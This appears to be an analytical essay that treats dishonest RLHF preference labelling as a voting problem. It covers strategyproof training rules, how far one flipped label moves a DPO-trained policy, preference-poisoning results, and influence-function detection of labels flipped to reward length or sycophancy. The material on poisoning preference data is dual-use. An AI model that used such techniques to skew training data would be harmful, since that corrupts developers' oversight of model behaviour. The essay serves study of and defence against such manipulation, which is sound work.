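# Does One Preference Label Matter? Annotator Manipulation and the Paradox of Voting

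## Preference labels, trained policies and the calculus of voting

A preference label is a person's report that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models collect thousands of these labels and train their models to give the kind of answer that people tend to prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator is anyone who supplies labels, from a paid contractor to a curious website visitor. An annotator with strong views on how the model should behave might try to steer it by labelling dishonestly. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much one label changes the model. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about a similar question, which is why anyone votes in an election with millions of voters when a single vote almost never decides it.

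### From labels to a trained policy

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, collects preference labels through a simple procedure. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt and sees two answers side by side, from models that the platform chooses and identifies only as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of four options (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad). The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The votes feed a public leaderboard, and the platform also releases batches of them as data. The batch examined in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) contains 135,634 judgments on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 27.5% of these are ties or "both bad" and so do not rank the two answers. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*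 (2026), visitors vote anonymously, and the language of the prompt is the only clue to what group they belong to.

Hired annotators work under more supervision. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, hired through two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, to label 40,476 samples. Three to five annotators independently rated each sample on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. The team at NVIDIA then kept the three annotations that agreed most with one another, discarded samples where even those three differed widely, and averaged the three annotations for each remaining sample. A label that differs sharply from the others may therefore never reach the training data.

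Meta's Community Alignment is a larger collection. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Each choice is among four answers rather than two. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, about 0.03% of the total, but her share of the influence on a model could be larger or smaller.

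Some datasets are smaller. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes with 6,858 web-development comparisons, all from real users who had spent between one and ten minutes trying out the two websites. Other preference datasets have no annotators in the ordinary sense. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from the answers that 2,000 people in 20 countries had given to a long-running survey of values. These people never compared two chatbot answers. Language models turned their survey answers into roughly 500,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. Human labels are still used alongside such substitutes. *RightDiff* (2026), a method for building reward models, uses a training mix that includes the human-labelled HelpSteer3 and pairs of computer programs in which the one with a deliberately planted bug counts as worse.

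A pile of labels is not yet something a model can learn from when it meets new prompts. The usual next step is to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for answers that people would be likelier to choose. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

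Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. To fit the scores, the developer adjusts the network to make the labels people gave as probable as possible under the formula. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the first of two answers, the best-fitting gap for that pair, taken alone, is about one point. In practice, most pairs receive only a few labels and one network is fitted to all of them, so each comparison also affects the scores of answers that nobody has labelled.

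The developer then trains the language model itself. In this setting researchers speak of a policy, which is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × (distance between π and the starting policy π₀).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, and a policy free to chase the score would collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The number β sets how much each unit of distance costs. The problem has an exact solution:

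π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The new policy is the old one with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its score, and β decides how steeply. Suppose the starting policy chooses between two answers with equal probability and the reward model puts the first one point ahead. With β = 10 the trained policy gives the first answer about 52.5% of the time, with β = 1 about 73%, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.99%. As β shrinks towards zero the policy comes to give the higher-scoring answer every time, however slim its lead.

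Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which reaches the same target without a separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. The constant Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards, and the developer can fit the policy directly to the labels. Each label then raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger effect when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The formula that the developer fits still includes the penalty strength β.

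### The calculus of voting

The other half of the comparison treats voters as economists treat consumers. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, Anthony Downs (1957) called a person rational if she pursues her goals, whatever they are, by the means that use the fewest resources. He assumed that the function of an election is to select a government, so rational behaviour at the polls is behaviour "oriented toward this end and no other". His example is a man who prefers party A but votes for party B because his wife has a tantrum whenever he does not. Downs granted that the man may be acting sensibly, given his home life, but the vote is irrational within the model because he uses a political device for a private purpose.

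On that view a vote is worth only what it does to the result. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook turned the reasoning into an equation in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, an article of 1968 in the *American Political Science Review*. The version that includes their own addition, D, reads

R = PB − C + D.

R is the net reward from voting, and a rational citizen votes if it is positive. B is the benefit to her if her candidate wins rather than the opponent. P is the probability that her vote is pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. C is the cost of voting, such as the trip, the queue and the time it takes to decide. D is the satisfaction she gets from the act itself, whoever wins, such as from having done a civic duty or stood up for a party.

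Downs put P at one in 100 million for an electorate of 100 million, according to Wikisum's *Riker and Ordeshook*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the article. If a voter values her candidate's victory at $10,000, PB is one hundredth of a cent. If voting takes half an hour that she values at $5, and D is zero, then R is minus $4.9999. R would be positive only if she valued the victory at more than $500 million. With the victory valued at $10,000, a pivotal chance a thousand times greater would raise PB to ten cents, which is still less than the $5.

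Almost every citizen faces a similar calculation, so the theory predicts that almost nobody votes. It predicts some turnout because if everyone else stayed at home, a single vote would decide the election and be well worth casting. Yet millions of people vote in every national election in a large democracy, a conflict with the theory known as the paradox of voting.

Riker and Ordeshook argued that P, the chance that one vote decides the election, rises as a race approaches a tie, so the size of the electorate alone does not determine it. Wikisum adds that people tend to overestimate P. A separate empirical literature examines how large P is in close races. Riker and Ordeshook also added D, a citizen's sense of duty, which can exceed C, the cost of voting. A citizen who values doing her duty at six dollars will spend five on voting even if PB is zero. Downs had already suggested a similar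 reward, the wish to keep democracy from collapsing for lack of voters, but it faces the original problem because one vote is no more likely to save democracy than to decide an election.

Adding D can make the explanation circular. If any satisfaction can count as a reason for voting, then people vote because they find it rewarding, and the evidence that they find it rewarding is that they vote. Downs admitted only political ends for this reason. In a 2006 commentary, Ordeshook wrote that his original purpose with Riker had been to show that people respond logically to how competitive an election is, and that the dispute over D came later. He also thought that critics applied a double standard, because nobody objects that "rational" loses its meaning when hunger is used to explain why people enter restaurants, although hunger is just as private as the satisfaction of doing one's duty. The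 analogy is limited, because hunger shows itself in many ways besides restaurant visits, whereas a sense of duty that a researcher infers from turnout alone can't explain turnout.

Riker and Ordeshook measured P, B, C and D separately. In American survey data from 1952, 1956 and 1960, they found that all four helped predict which respondents said they had voted. Later critics, whose objection Wikisum records, replied that this shows only that a higher P, B or D makes a person more likely to vote. It does not show that the terms add up to a positive number for the people who voted, and the paradox is about that sum.

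Many voters also abandon the small party they like best for a larger one with a chance of winning. A person who votes purely out of duty, or to affirm her loyalties, has no obvious reason to do this. It makes sense only for someone who cares about the result and acts as though her vote might affect it. PB therefore seems to influence which party people choose, even when it is far too small to make them turn out.

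### Misreports, manipulation and strategyproofness

An annotator misreports when her label differs from her honest answer to the question she was asked. For example, an annotator told to pick the more helpful of two answers might find the first more helpful but choose the second. This is the exact counterpart of a small party's supporter voting for a larger party.

Whether an annotator is misreporting depends on the question asked. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, asked participants to choose the answer they themselves would prefer to receive. Agarwal and colleagues tested their trained models by asking people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held in their country. A Brazilian who disagrees with most of her compatriots and picks the answer she personally likes would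 be answering honestly in the first study but misreporting in the second.

Honest people are also inconsistent, which makes a misreport hard to spot. Ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the researchers found slight preferences so unstable that they left them out of their later tests. Still, if about a third of honest judgments can change, one surprising label is no evidence of dishonesty.

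Instrumental manipulation is misreporting a preference in order to change the trained policy. For example, an annotator might find a beef recipe better written and more useful than a lentil recipe, but pick the lentil recipe because she wants future models to recommend vegetarian food. An annotator who clicks at random to finish sooner also misreports, but she is not trying to change the policy.

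*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea using the Bradley-Terry model. Each annotator has her own reward function. If she is honest, her labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for that function, which allow for occasional mistakes. If she is strategic, she labels as though she had a different reward function, chosen so that the resulting policy suits her better. The paper defines misreporting in terms of reward functions rather than individual labels to distinguish manipulation from the correction of random noise.

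A training rule is strategyproof if no annotator can do better by misreporting, whatever labels the others supply. For example, three annotators each report how long they would like answers to be, and their honest wishes are 100, 200 and 600 words. If the developer trains towards the mean, the target is 300 words, but the rule is not strategyproof because the third annotator can raise the target to the 600 she wants by claiming to want 1,500. If the developer uses the median, which is strategyproof here, the target is 200 words and she cannot raise it by exaggerating.

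Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two published methods for learning from annotators who disagree are not strategyproof. They also prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof rule may in the worst case give the annotators no more than 1/k of the total benefit they would get from the best policy. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. By that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter's wishes or choose between only two fixed options. A policy that serves one annotator may be terrible for all the others, and two options chosen in advance may both be bad.

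A rule is strictly strategyproof only if no annotator could gain anything from a false report, not even a benefit worth a hundredth of a cent to her. The weaker notion of ε-strategyproofness allows gains of up to ε. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an ε-strategyproof rule that takes a median over the reward functions it estimates for the annotators. Under some further assumptions about the data, their bound on ε shrinks as each annotator labels more pairs.

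## The argument that one annotator has no reason to manipulate

The calculus of voting carries over to preference labels with few changes. Applied to an annotator who wants to steer a model with false labels, it gives the following argument:

1. One label moves the trained policy only a tiny fraction, δ, of the way from the policy she dislikes to the policy she wants.
2. Her stake B, the value to her of the whole change, has some upper limit.
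3. Misreporting costs her something.
4. A rational annotator misreports only if she expects to gain more than it costs her.
5. Therefore a rational annotator does not manipulate.

The product δB replaces PB in Riker and Ordeshook's equation. P is the probability that one vote decides the election, whereas δ is usually a small but certain change in the policy. If the annotator values every step towards her preferred policy equally, moving one millionth of the way for certain is worth as much to her as a one-in-a-million chance of moving the whole way. Sometimes a label can only affect a discrete outcome, such as which of two models a company releases, and the expected value of δ is then the probability that her label is pivotal.

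As it stands, the argument has a gap, because a tiny number times a limited one can still exceed a small cost. If δ is one in a million and B is $10,000, a false label is worth one cent to the annotator, and she should give it if it costs her half a cent. The conclusion needs amounts as well as adjectives. An annotator misreports if and only if

δB + e > g + c.

All the terms are in money per label. The expressive benefit e is what she gains from giving the false label regardless of its effect, and it is negative if lying bothers her. The pay gap g is the pay she expects to lose by misreporting, and c covers any other cost, such as the effort of working out which false label would help. Suppose δB is one cent and e is zero. If an honest label earns her 50 cents on average, a false one earns 48, and choosing the false one takes effort worth one cent, then misreporting gains her one cent and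 costs her three, so she labels honestly. If the pay is the same either way and the choice takes no effort, she gains one cent by misreporting, so she gives the false label.

These are the annotator's own estimates, which may be wrong. Dowding's *Is it Rational to Vote?* (2005), a review of attempts to solve the voting paradox, cites survey evidence that people massively overestimate their chance of casting the deciding vote. An annotator who thinks her label counts a thousand times more than it does will act as though the cent were $10.

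### Turning out and choosing a label

In the paradox of voting, a voter deciding whether to go to the polls compares an expected benefit of a hundredth of a cent with $5 worth of her time. An annotator has to read both answers and click on one whichever label she chooses, so that effort gives her no reason to prefer either label. Neither does any pay that doesn't depend on her choice. If the false label has no other disadvantage compared with the true one, a hundredth of a cent is enough reason to choose it.

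An annotator with tiny influence is therefore nearly indifferent, but she still leans slightly towards the false label. Almost any other consideration can decide which label she gives. A small risk to her pay or a few seconds of extra thought is enough to keep her honest, and a small pleasure in giving the false label is enough to make her lie.

Some hold that rational choice theory explains how people vote but not why they turn out. Dowding calls this view the marginalist solution and attributes it to Brian Barry and Bernard Grofman. Its supporters also expect the theory to predict changes at the margin, such as higher turnout when a race is close. In a review by André Blais, 28 of 33 studies of closeness suggest that it does raise turnout, although the real cause may be that parties campaign harder in close races. The corresponding prediction for annotators is that misreports become rarer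 as g or c rises, even if nobody can say how many there will be.

Near-indifference between a sincere and a tactical vote can also be an argument for sincerity. In *To vote or not to vote*, Owen and Grofman (1984) addressed Americans who preferred John Anderson for president in 1980 but heard that a vote for him would be wasted. They replied that a vote for Carter or Reagan would be wasted too. Even if each of eight million Californians had tossed a coin, one voter would have had about a one-in-3,000 chance of deciding the state. Multiplying this by a one-in-seven chance that California decided the election gives one in 21,000, and Reagan's actual lead reduced that to practically nothing. They concluded that since the vote won't matter, a citizen who votes at all may as well have the satisfaction of choosing the candidate she prefers. Without that satisfaction, even a one-in-a-billion chance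 of stopping the worse major candidate would favour the tactical vote, so the argument gives an annotator a reason to answer honestly only if she likes doing so.

Turnout differs from labelling in another way, because a vote gains value when other citizens stay at home. Owen and Grofman calculated that, at equilibrium, about 2B²/(πC²) people vote in an evenly divided electorate, where B is the value of victory and C is the burden of voting. If B is a thousand times C, roughly 640,000 people vote, however many are eligible. The number falls to around 10,000 with a 51–49 split and around 200 with a 60–40 split. A lone manipulator gains no similar advantage when the other annotators are honest, because they still supply labels, which dilute hers as much as false ones would.

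Taking the job in order to influence the model is the real equivalent of turning out to vote. This takes hours rather than seconds, but unlike voting, it earns a wage. If the median annotator for Community Alignment had influence in proportion to her 67 labels, and valued the whole change in policy at $10,000, her labels would together be worth about $2.87 to her. That is small compared with an hour's pay, so it would sway only someone who was already close to taking the job for the money. An unpaid visitor to Chatbot Arena is more like a voter, although she doesn't have to travel to vote.

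Some of the effort of taking part is needed only once. Owen and Grofman observe that for many citizens the effort is in registering and finding the polling place, after which voting may be easy. Similarly, an annotator who has qualified for the work can add another label with little effort. There appears to be no published estimate of how many people take annotation work to steer a model. Even a few would matter for the argument, because they would tend to have an unusually large B or e and not be close to indifferent.

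### Knowing which false label would help

The annotator who prefers the beef recipe but picks the lentil one to push the model towards vegetarian food can't be sure her choice will have that effect, because the label doesn't record her reason. If the lentil recipe is also shorter, the label rewards short answers too. Suppose she is right about the direction with probability q, and a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good. Her expected gain is then (2q − 1)δB, which is half of δB when q is 75% and zero when q is 50%.

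The annotator could improve her odds by studying how preference training works, but Anthony Downs's argument about voters explains why few people in her position would. A voter who picks the wrong party for lack of information loses the difference between the parties only if her vote decides the election. The information is therefore worth that difference multiplied by her chance of being decisive. That is almost nothing, because her vote is "lost in a sea of other votes", as Downs writes in a passage that Dowding quotes. Economists call it rational ignorance when a person does best not to learn something because learning it takes more time and effort than the knowledge is worth to her.

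The amounts for an annotator are similarly small. With an equal share of influence in a dataset the size of Community Alignment and a stake of $10,000, one label is worth 4.3 cents to her. At $28 an hour she earns that in less than six seconds, so she should spend no longer than that on finding the most useful lie. But she can reuse what she learns. Over 67 labels it is worth up to $2.87, or about six minutes of her time, and over many thousands of labels it could justify several hours of reading. Some annotators will also already know enough or enjoy finding out, so their c may be close to zero. Dowding makes the point about enjoyment for voters who follow politics for pleasure and so count information as a benefit.

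Rational ignorance affects honest labels as well. According to Dowding, Downs saw ignorant voting, rather than abstention, as the real danger. When δ is small, a label's effect on the policy gives an annotator little reason to plan a lie, but it also gives her little reason to check which of two medical answers is correct.

### Strategy-proofness in the large

Economists who design auctions and school admissions have formalized the idea that manipulation stops being worthwhile when there are many participants. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) proposed this as a standard for markets in which exact strategyproofness rules out too many otherwise good procedures. Suppose the other participants' reports are drawn independently from a probability distribution that gives every possible report some chance. A procedure is strategy-proof in the large if, for any such distribution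 and any small amount ε, nobody can expect to gain more than ε by misreporting once there are enough participants.

Like ε-strategyproofness, the standard allows small gains from lying, but it limits only the average gain over the reports that others might make. A lie may still gain a participant a lot against one particular set of reports, provided that the participant can't predict that set.

Azevedo and Budish illustrate the standard with two ways of selling identical items, such as government bonds. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same price, which depends on where demand meets supply. Suppose there are two bonds per bidder and everyone else asks for exactly two at $100. A bidder who also wants two can ask for only one, which leaves a bond unsold and brings the price down to zero, however many bidders there are. But she would have to know that the other bids balance the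 supply. When bids vary at random she can't know this, and her chance of moving the price shrinks as the auction grows, so the uniform-price auction meets the standard. In a pay-as-bid auction, every winner pays what she bid. If the lowest winning bid will be around $90, a bidder who values a bond at $100 does better to bid $91 than $100. This remains true however many competitors she has, so the pay-as-bid auction fails the standard.

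The proof separates two ways a participant could gain by reporting someone else's preferences. She receives what the procedure gives to people who report those preferences, and she slightly changes the totals that determine what everyone gets. If nobody prefers another participant's allocation to their own, the first effect brings her no gain. She can then gain only through her influence on the totals, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of participants.

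The square root comes from the same arithmetic as a tied election. One vote breaks a tie only if all the others split evenly. Owen and Grofman put the chance of this at about 0.0008 among a million voters who are equally likely to choose either side, and at 0.00008 among 100 million, so a hundredfold increase in voters cuts it only tenfold. If each voter instead has a 60% chance of favouring one candidate, the chance of an even split is around one in 100 billion with just 1,000 voters. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) applies similar reasoning to electricity. A consumer profits from understating her demand only if this shifts the market price, and the probability of such a shift also falls with the square root of the number of consumers.

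People seem to respond to the difference between the two kinds of procedure. Azevedo and Budish cite studies that found considerable underbidding in pay-as-bid auctions but very little in uniform-price ones, even with as few as 13 bidders. When the Wharton School adopted a course-allocation system that meets their standard, it told students in its training manual not to bother with strategy, because one student among 1,600 can't influence the prices.

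But the result gives less reassurance about annotators. A student who lies about which courses she wants may end up in the wrong ones, so she benefits personally from honesty, whereas all the voters in an election get the same government. Azevedo and Budish point out that any voting rule that treats voters alike meets their standard, but only because no single voter affects the result in the limit, and they advise against using the standard for voting. They also define a strict version, under which honesty must beat at least one false report in at least one situation by a margin that doesn't vanish as the number of participants grows. Voting fails this test, and so does preference labelling at flat pay, because the annotator gets almost exactly the same benefit from the trained model whichever label she gives. A pay gap could give her a personal reason to be honest.

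Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, object to this whole family of standards. The standards limit how much each participant can gain, on the assumption that she will be content with almost the best result. They don't guarantee that honesty is the best choice for any fixed share of participants, and a small share of misreports may change the outcome substantially. This objection is serious for labels. If each of 10,000 annotators could gain a hundredth of a cent by lying, they would all count as practically honest under these standards, although nothing would stop them from lying, together or separately.

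Nguyen and colleagues propose a stricter requirement called uniform strategyproofness, which requires that in a large enough market, it must be very likely that honesty is the best choice for everyone at once. Their method counts how many people report each kind of preference and rounds the counts up to points on a grid with a random starting position. If the points are 100 apart, adding one report to a count changes the rounded figure only one time in 100, so a single false report usually has no effect. A coarser grid gives stronger protection but less accurate information about what people want. A developer could in principle round label counts in a similar way, so that most single lies would gain nothing. That would remove the slight incentive to lie, but it would leave the annotator indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

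### Objections to expected-value reasoning

The argument assumes that a rational person multiplies what she might gain by how likely she is to gain it, or by how far her label moves the policy. In *The Paradox of Not Voting* (1974), Ferejohn and Fiorina rejected this assumption for elections. They held that a voter may have no usable estimate of her chance of being decisive, and that she can then reasonably follow a different rule, minimax regret. For each action, she asks how much worse off she could be than if she had chosen the best action for the situation. She then picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

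Suppose a voter values her candidate's victory at $10,000 and her time at $5, and a coin toss settles ties. If she votes and it makes no difference, she regrets the $5. If she stays at home when her vote would have turned a defeat into a tie, she has given up a 50% chance of victory, worth $5,000, and regrets $4,995. To minimize her largest possible regret, she should therefore vote. The same holds whenever voting costs less than a quarter of what victory is worth, however unlikely a tie is. An annotator who reasons this way might lie merely because she can imagine a case in which one label decides the whole policy.

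Dowding collects several objections to a rule that ignores probability. Voters know something about the odds in an election. The rule can't explain why turnout rises in close races, and it implies that turnout should rise when an extreme candidate stands, even one with little support. A voter who followed it would also have to stay at home for fear of a fatal accident on the way to the polls, which Dowding notes may well be more likely than casting a decisive vote.

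These replies are even stronger for annotators. An annotator who knows that a dataset contains hundreds of thousands of labels can roughly bound δ from above, and the policy usually shifts by degrees. Her lie might also push the model the wrong way. If it could do as much harm as good, her largest possible regret from lying is at least as great as her largest possible regret from honesty, unless she enjoys the lie itself.

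Ferejohn and Fiorina found that a voter who follows minimax regret never votes for her second choice among three candidates, whereas one who maximizes expected value sometimes does. Minimax regret therefore explains why people turn out, but not why they vote tactically, which is the counterpart of giving a false label.

Robert Grafstein offered a different answer to the problem that one vote has little effect, and Dowding discusses it too. Grafstein argued that a voter may treat her own choice as evidence of what similar people will do. An annotator who decides to lie would then expect like-minded annotators to lie too, and could credit her decision with far more than one δ. Dowding objects that a person can't make a similar colleague go for a walk by going for one herself. Supporters of evidential decision theory, the approach Grafstein takes, can accept this and still deny that only causal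 effects should count. Anyone who counts only causal effects will credit the annotator with just the effect of her own label, unless her decision leads others to follow.

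## How far one label moves a trained policy

A small but certain change in a policy can matter as much as a small chance of deciding an election, but the two add up differently. Suppose each label moves a policy by one ten-thousandth of the distance between two policies. An annotator who gives 100 such labels moves it by about a hundredth of that distance, whereas a citizen who cast 100 votes would not change the result of an election won by 1,000. How closely a label resembles a vote depends largely on β, the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained policy close to its starting point.

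### One flipped label among 10,000

Suppose 10,000 annotators compare the same two answers, a beef recipe and a lentil recipe, and 60% of them favour the beef. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that best fits these labels is the natural logarithm of 6,000/4,000, or about 0.405. One of the 6,000 now falsely chooses the lentil recipe instead. The beef recipe loses a label, which lowers the gap by about 1/6,000, and the lentil recipe gains one, which lowers it by about 1/4,000. Together these come to

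1/(10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.0004.

If a share p of n labels favour the first answer, flipping one label moves the gap by about 1/(n × p × (1 − p)).

The effect on the policy depends on β. If the starting policy gives the two recipes equal odds, the trained policy gives the beef recipe with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap/β)). With β = 0.1, this probability is 0.983, and the flipped label lowers it by 0.00007. Over a million requests, about 70 more would get the lentil recipe. If the labels had been evenly split, the flip would have moved the probability by 0.001, about fourteen times as much, because the probability changes fastest near a tie.

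The table gives the shift for four values of β. The amounts in brackets are what each shift is worth to an annotator who values the whole change, from always beef to always lentil, at $10,000.

| β | Labels split 50–50 | Labels split 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 ($1) | 0.0001 ($1) |
| 0.1 | 0.001 ($10) | 0.00007 (70 cents) |
| 0.01 | 0.01 ($100) | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 (about $990) | practically 0 |

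At β = 1 the policy reproduces the shares of the labels, so each flip moves it by 1/n. At β = 0.001 it is close to a majority vote. A lead of ten labels, 5,005 to 4,995, makes the leading recipe appear 88% of the time, and a lead of 50 labels makes it appear more than 99.99% of the time. At a 60–40 split the losing recipe has a probability of about one in 10¹⁷⁶. Flipping one label in its favor raises that probability by half, which is too small a change to notice. With weak regularization, meaning a small β, one label therefore matters a great deal near a tie and has no noticeable effect otherwise, even in the smooth case. A developer who sets the finished model always to give its most probable answer gets a majority vote at any β.

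An annotator who doesn't know how the other labels will fall can't tell which column of the table applies to her. Suppose she considers every possible count of labels for the lentil recipe among the other 9,999, from 0 to 9,999, equally likely. For each count, her choice changes the policy's probability of recommending lentils by some amount. These 10,000 changes add up to one because together they take the policy from never recommending lentils to always recommending them, so the average change is exactly 1/10,000. This average is the same for every β, although a small β concentrates nearly all the change in a few counts near the middle and a large β spreads it out. With a stake of $10,000, her label is worth $1 to her on average.

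Complete ignorance of this kind is unusual. An annotator who is confident that about 60% of people prefer the beef recipe should expect almost no influence when β is 0.001, and one who predicts a near-tie should expect an influence far greater than 1/n.

Even with a very small β, the effect of a label becomes predictable again if it extends to many prompts. Suppose the 10,000 labels are evenly split and teach the model a general leaning towards vegetarian food, which shifts the reward gap by the same amount on a million cooking prompts whose gaps range evenly from −2 to 2. A shift of 0.0004 then changes the sign of the gap on one prompt in 10,000, so about 100 of the million prompts switch from a meat dish to a vegetarian one. The annotator can predict roughly how many prompts will switch, but not which ones. Each prompt is like a separate election, and among a million some are bound to be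 close enough for one label to decide. The effect of a label is unpredictable only when it affects few prompts, or when the developer uses the labels for a single decision.

Few datasets contain 10,000 labels on one pair of answers. When only a handful of labels are relevant to a question, each one can move the policy much further.

### The gradient shift in direct preference optimization

The recipe example has a single number to fit. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives an exact result for many prompts at once. It studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to labels without a separate reward model, and considers log-linear policies. In such a policy, a fixed list of numbers, called features, describes each answer, and training sets a weight for each feature. An answer's probability is proportional to the exponential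 of the weighted sum of its features. For recipes, one feature might record whether the dish contains meat and another how long the text is.

DPO looks for the weights that minimize a loss, which measures how badly the policy fits the labels. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast it changes as each weight changes, and at the best fit every entry is zero. Yang and colleagues prove that flipping one label changes the gradient by

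o × β × (features of the first answer − features of the second answer),

where o is +1 if the original label favoured the first answer and −1 if it favoured the second. The weights don't appear in this expression. A flip therefore gives the same push at every stage of training and whatever labels the other annotators supply.

A label pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the current policy implies for the opposite choice. The probabilities of the two choices sum to one, so flipping a label changes the pull by the same amount whatever the policy implies. Suppose the policy implies a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer. A label for the first answer then pulls with a strength of 0.27, and a label for the second pulls the other way with a strength of 0.73. Replacing one with the other changes the pull by 0.27 + 0.73 = 1. If the policy implies 99%, the strengths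 are 0.01 and 0.99, and the change is again 1.

The same change in the gradient moves the policy farther when the loss has less curvature, meaning that the gradient grows more slowly as the weights leave their best fit. Yang and colleagues show that a leftover gradient of size ε puts the weights at most ε/m from the best fit, where m is the smallest curvature in any direction. They scale the features so that flipping one label changes the gradient by at most 2β, which moves the weights by at most 2β/m. Each additional label about the same features adds curvature, so one label's influence falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels. It falls more slowly when the other labels are about different features.

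Yang and colleagues also point out that a smaller β weakens each flip's effect on the gradient. This is consistent with the table, where a smaller β made a label at an even split stronger, because the curvature that comes from the labels shrinks faster than the push. The push is proportional to β and the curvature to β², so the weights move by an amount proportional to 1/β. In the recipe example with β = 0.1, the push is 0.1 and the curvature is 10,000 × 0.1² × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. Dividing the push by the curvature gives about 0.004, which is also the change in the reward gap divided by β.

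The paper's loss has a second penalty, λ, which holds the weights near their starting values. If λ supplies most of the curvature, a smaller β reduces a label's effect on the policy. The policy resembles an election only when both penalties are weak compared with the labels.

The formula also shows a limit on what an annotator can achieve with a false label. Her label moves the policy only along the difference in features between the two answers the developer gave her, so she has almost no influence when those features are nearly the same.

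Large language models don't have a fixed list of features, because training changes how the network represents each answer. Yang and colleagues derive the exact gradient shift from a flipped label for neural networks too, but it varies with the current weights. The loss may also have many low points, and then a small gradient no longer guarantees that the weights are near the ones training will find. If a separate reward model computes the reward as a weighted sum of features, a flipped label again shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The effect on the policy then depends on a second stage of training, which Yang and colleagues' guarantees don't cover.

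### Estimating one label's effect in a large network

The most direct way to measure a label's effect is to train the model twice, once with the label and once without it. With a large network and thousands of labels this is too expensive. Influence functions, a tool from the statistics of outliers, estimate the effect from a single trained model. As Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, explain, the idea is to give one training example slightly more weight and calculate how fast the fitted parameters change. For any number f that depends on the parameters, such as the reward gap between two recipes, the influence of a label is

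−(gradient of f) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's own loss).

The factors, from right to left, are how hard the label pulls on the parameters, how far the parameters move in response, and how much f changes as a result. The estimated change in the reward gap from removing one of the 6,000 beef labels is that label's pull, 0.4, divided by the total curvature, 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2,400. This gives 0.0001667, which agrees with the exact change to within one part in 10,000.

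The formula assumes a smooth loss with a single lowest point, which the recipe example has and a neural network generally doesn't. The curvature is also hard to work with, because a network with millions of parameters has a curvature table with millions of rows and columns. Min and colleagues replaced its inverse with an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 labels took about 11 hours, and computing all the influence scores then took a minute and a half.

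They tested the method on reward models built from the language model Llama-3-8B, using 15,000 human labels about which answer was more helpful. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In another they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, the one that flattered the user or agreed too readily. They then calculated how much each label worsened the reward model's predictions on a separate set of trusted comparisons, and checked whether the flipped labels had the worst scores.

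The scores separated flipped labels from untouched ones moderately well. A randomly chosen flipped label had a worse score than a randomly chosen untouched one about 80% of the time for length and about 71% of the time for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and the other statistical detectors tested reached about 60%. In the original data, which had no planted errors, reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels with the worst scores for length to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

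This is good evidence that influence functions carry information about individual labels in a network of this size. It is weaker evidence about δ, how far one label moves the policy, because the experiments tested how the estimates rank labels, and estimates that were all a thousand times too large would still rank them correctly. The experiments also concerned the reward model's predictions rather than the behaviour of a policy trained on its scores. When Min and colleagues took the trusted comparisons from a different dataset, the rate of correct rankings for length fell from 80% to 62%. They warn that the error may grow with the size of the model, and that nobody can check it against exact values, which are infeasible to compute for large language models.

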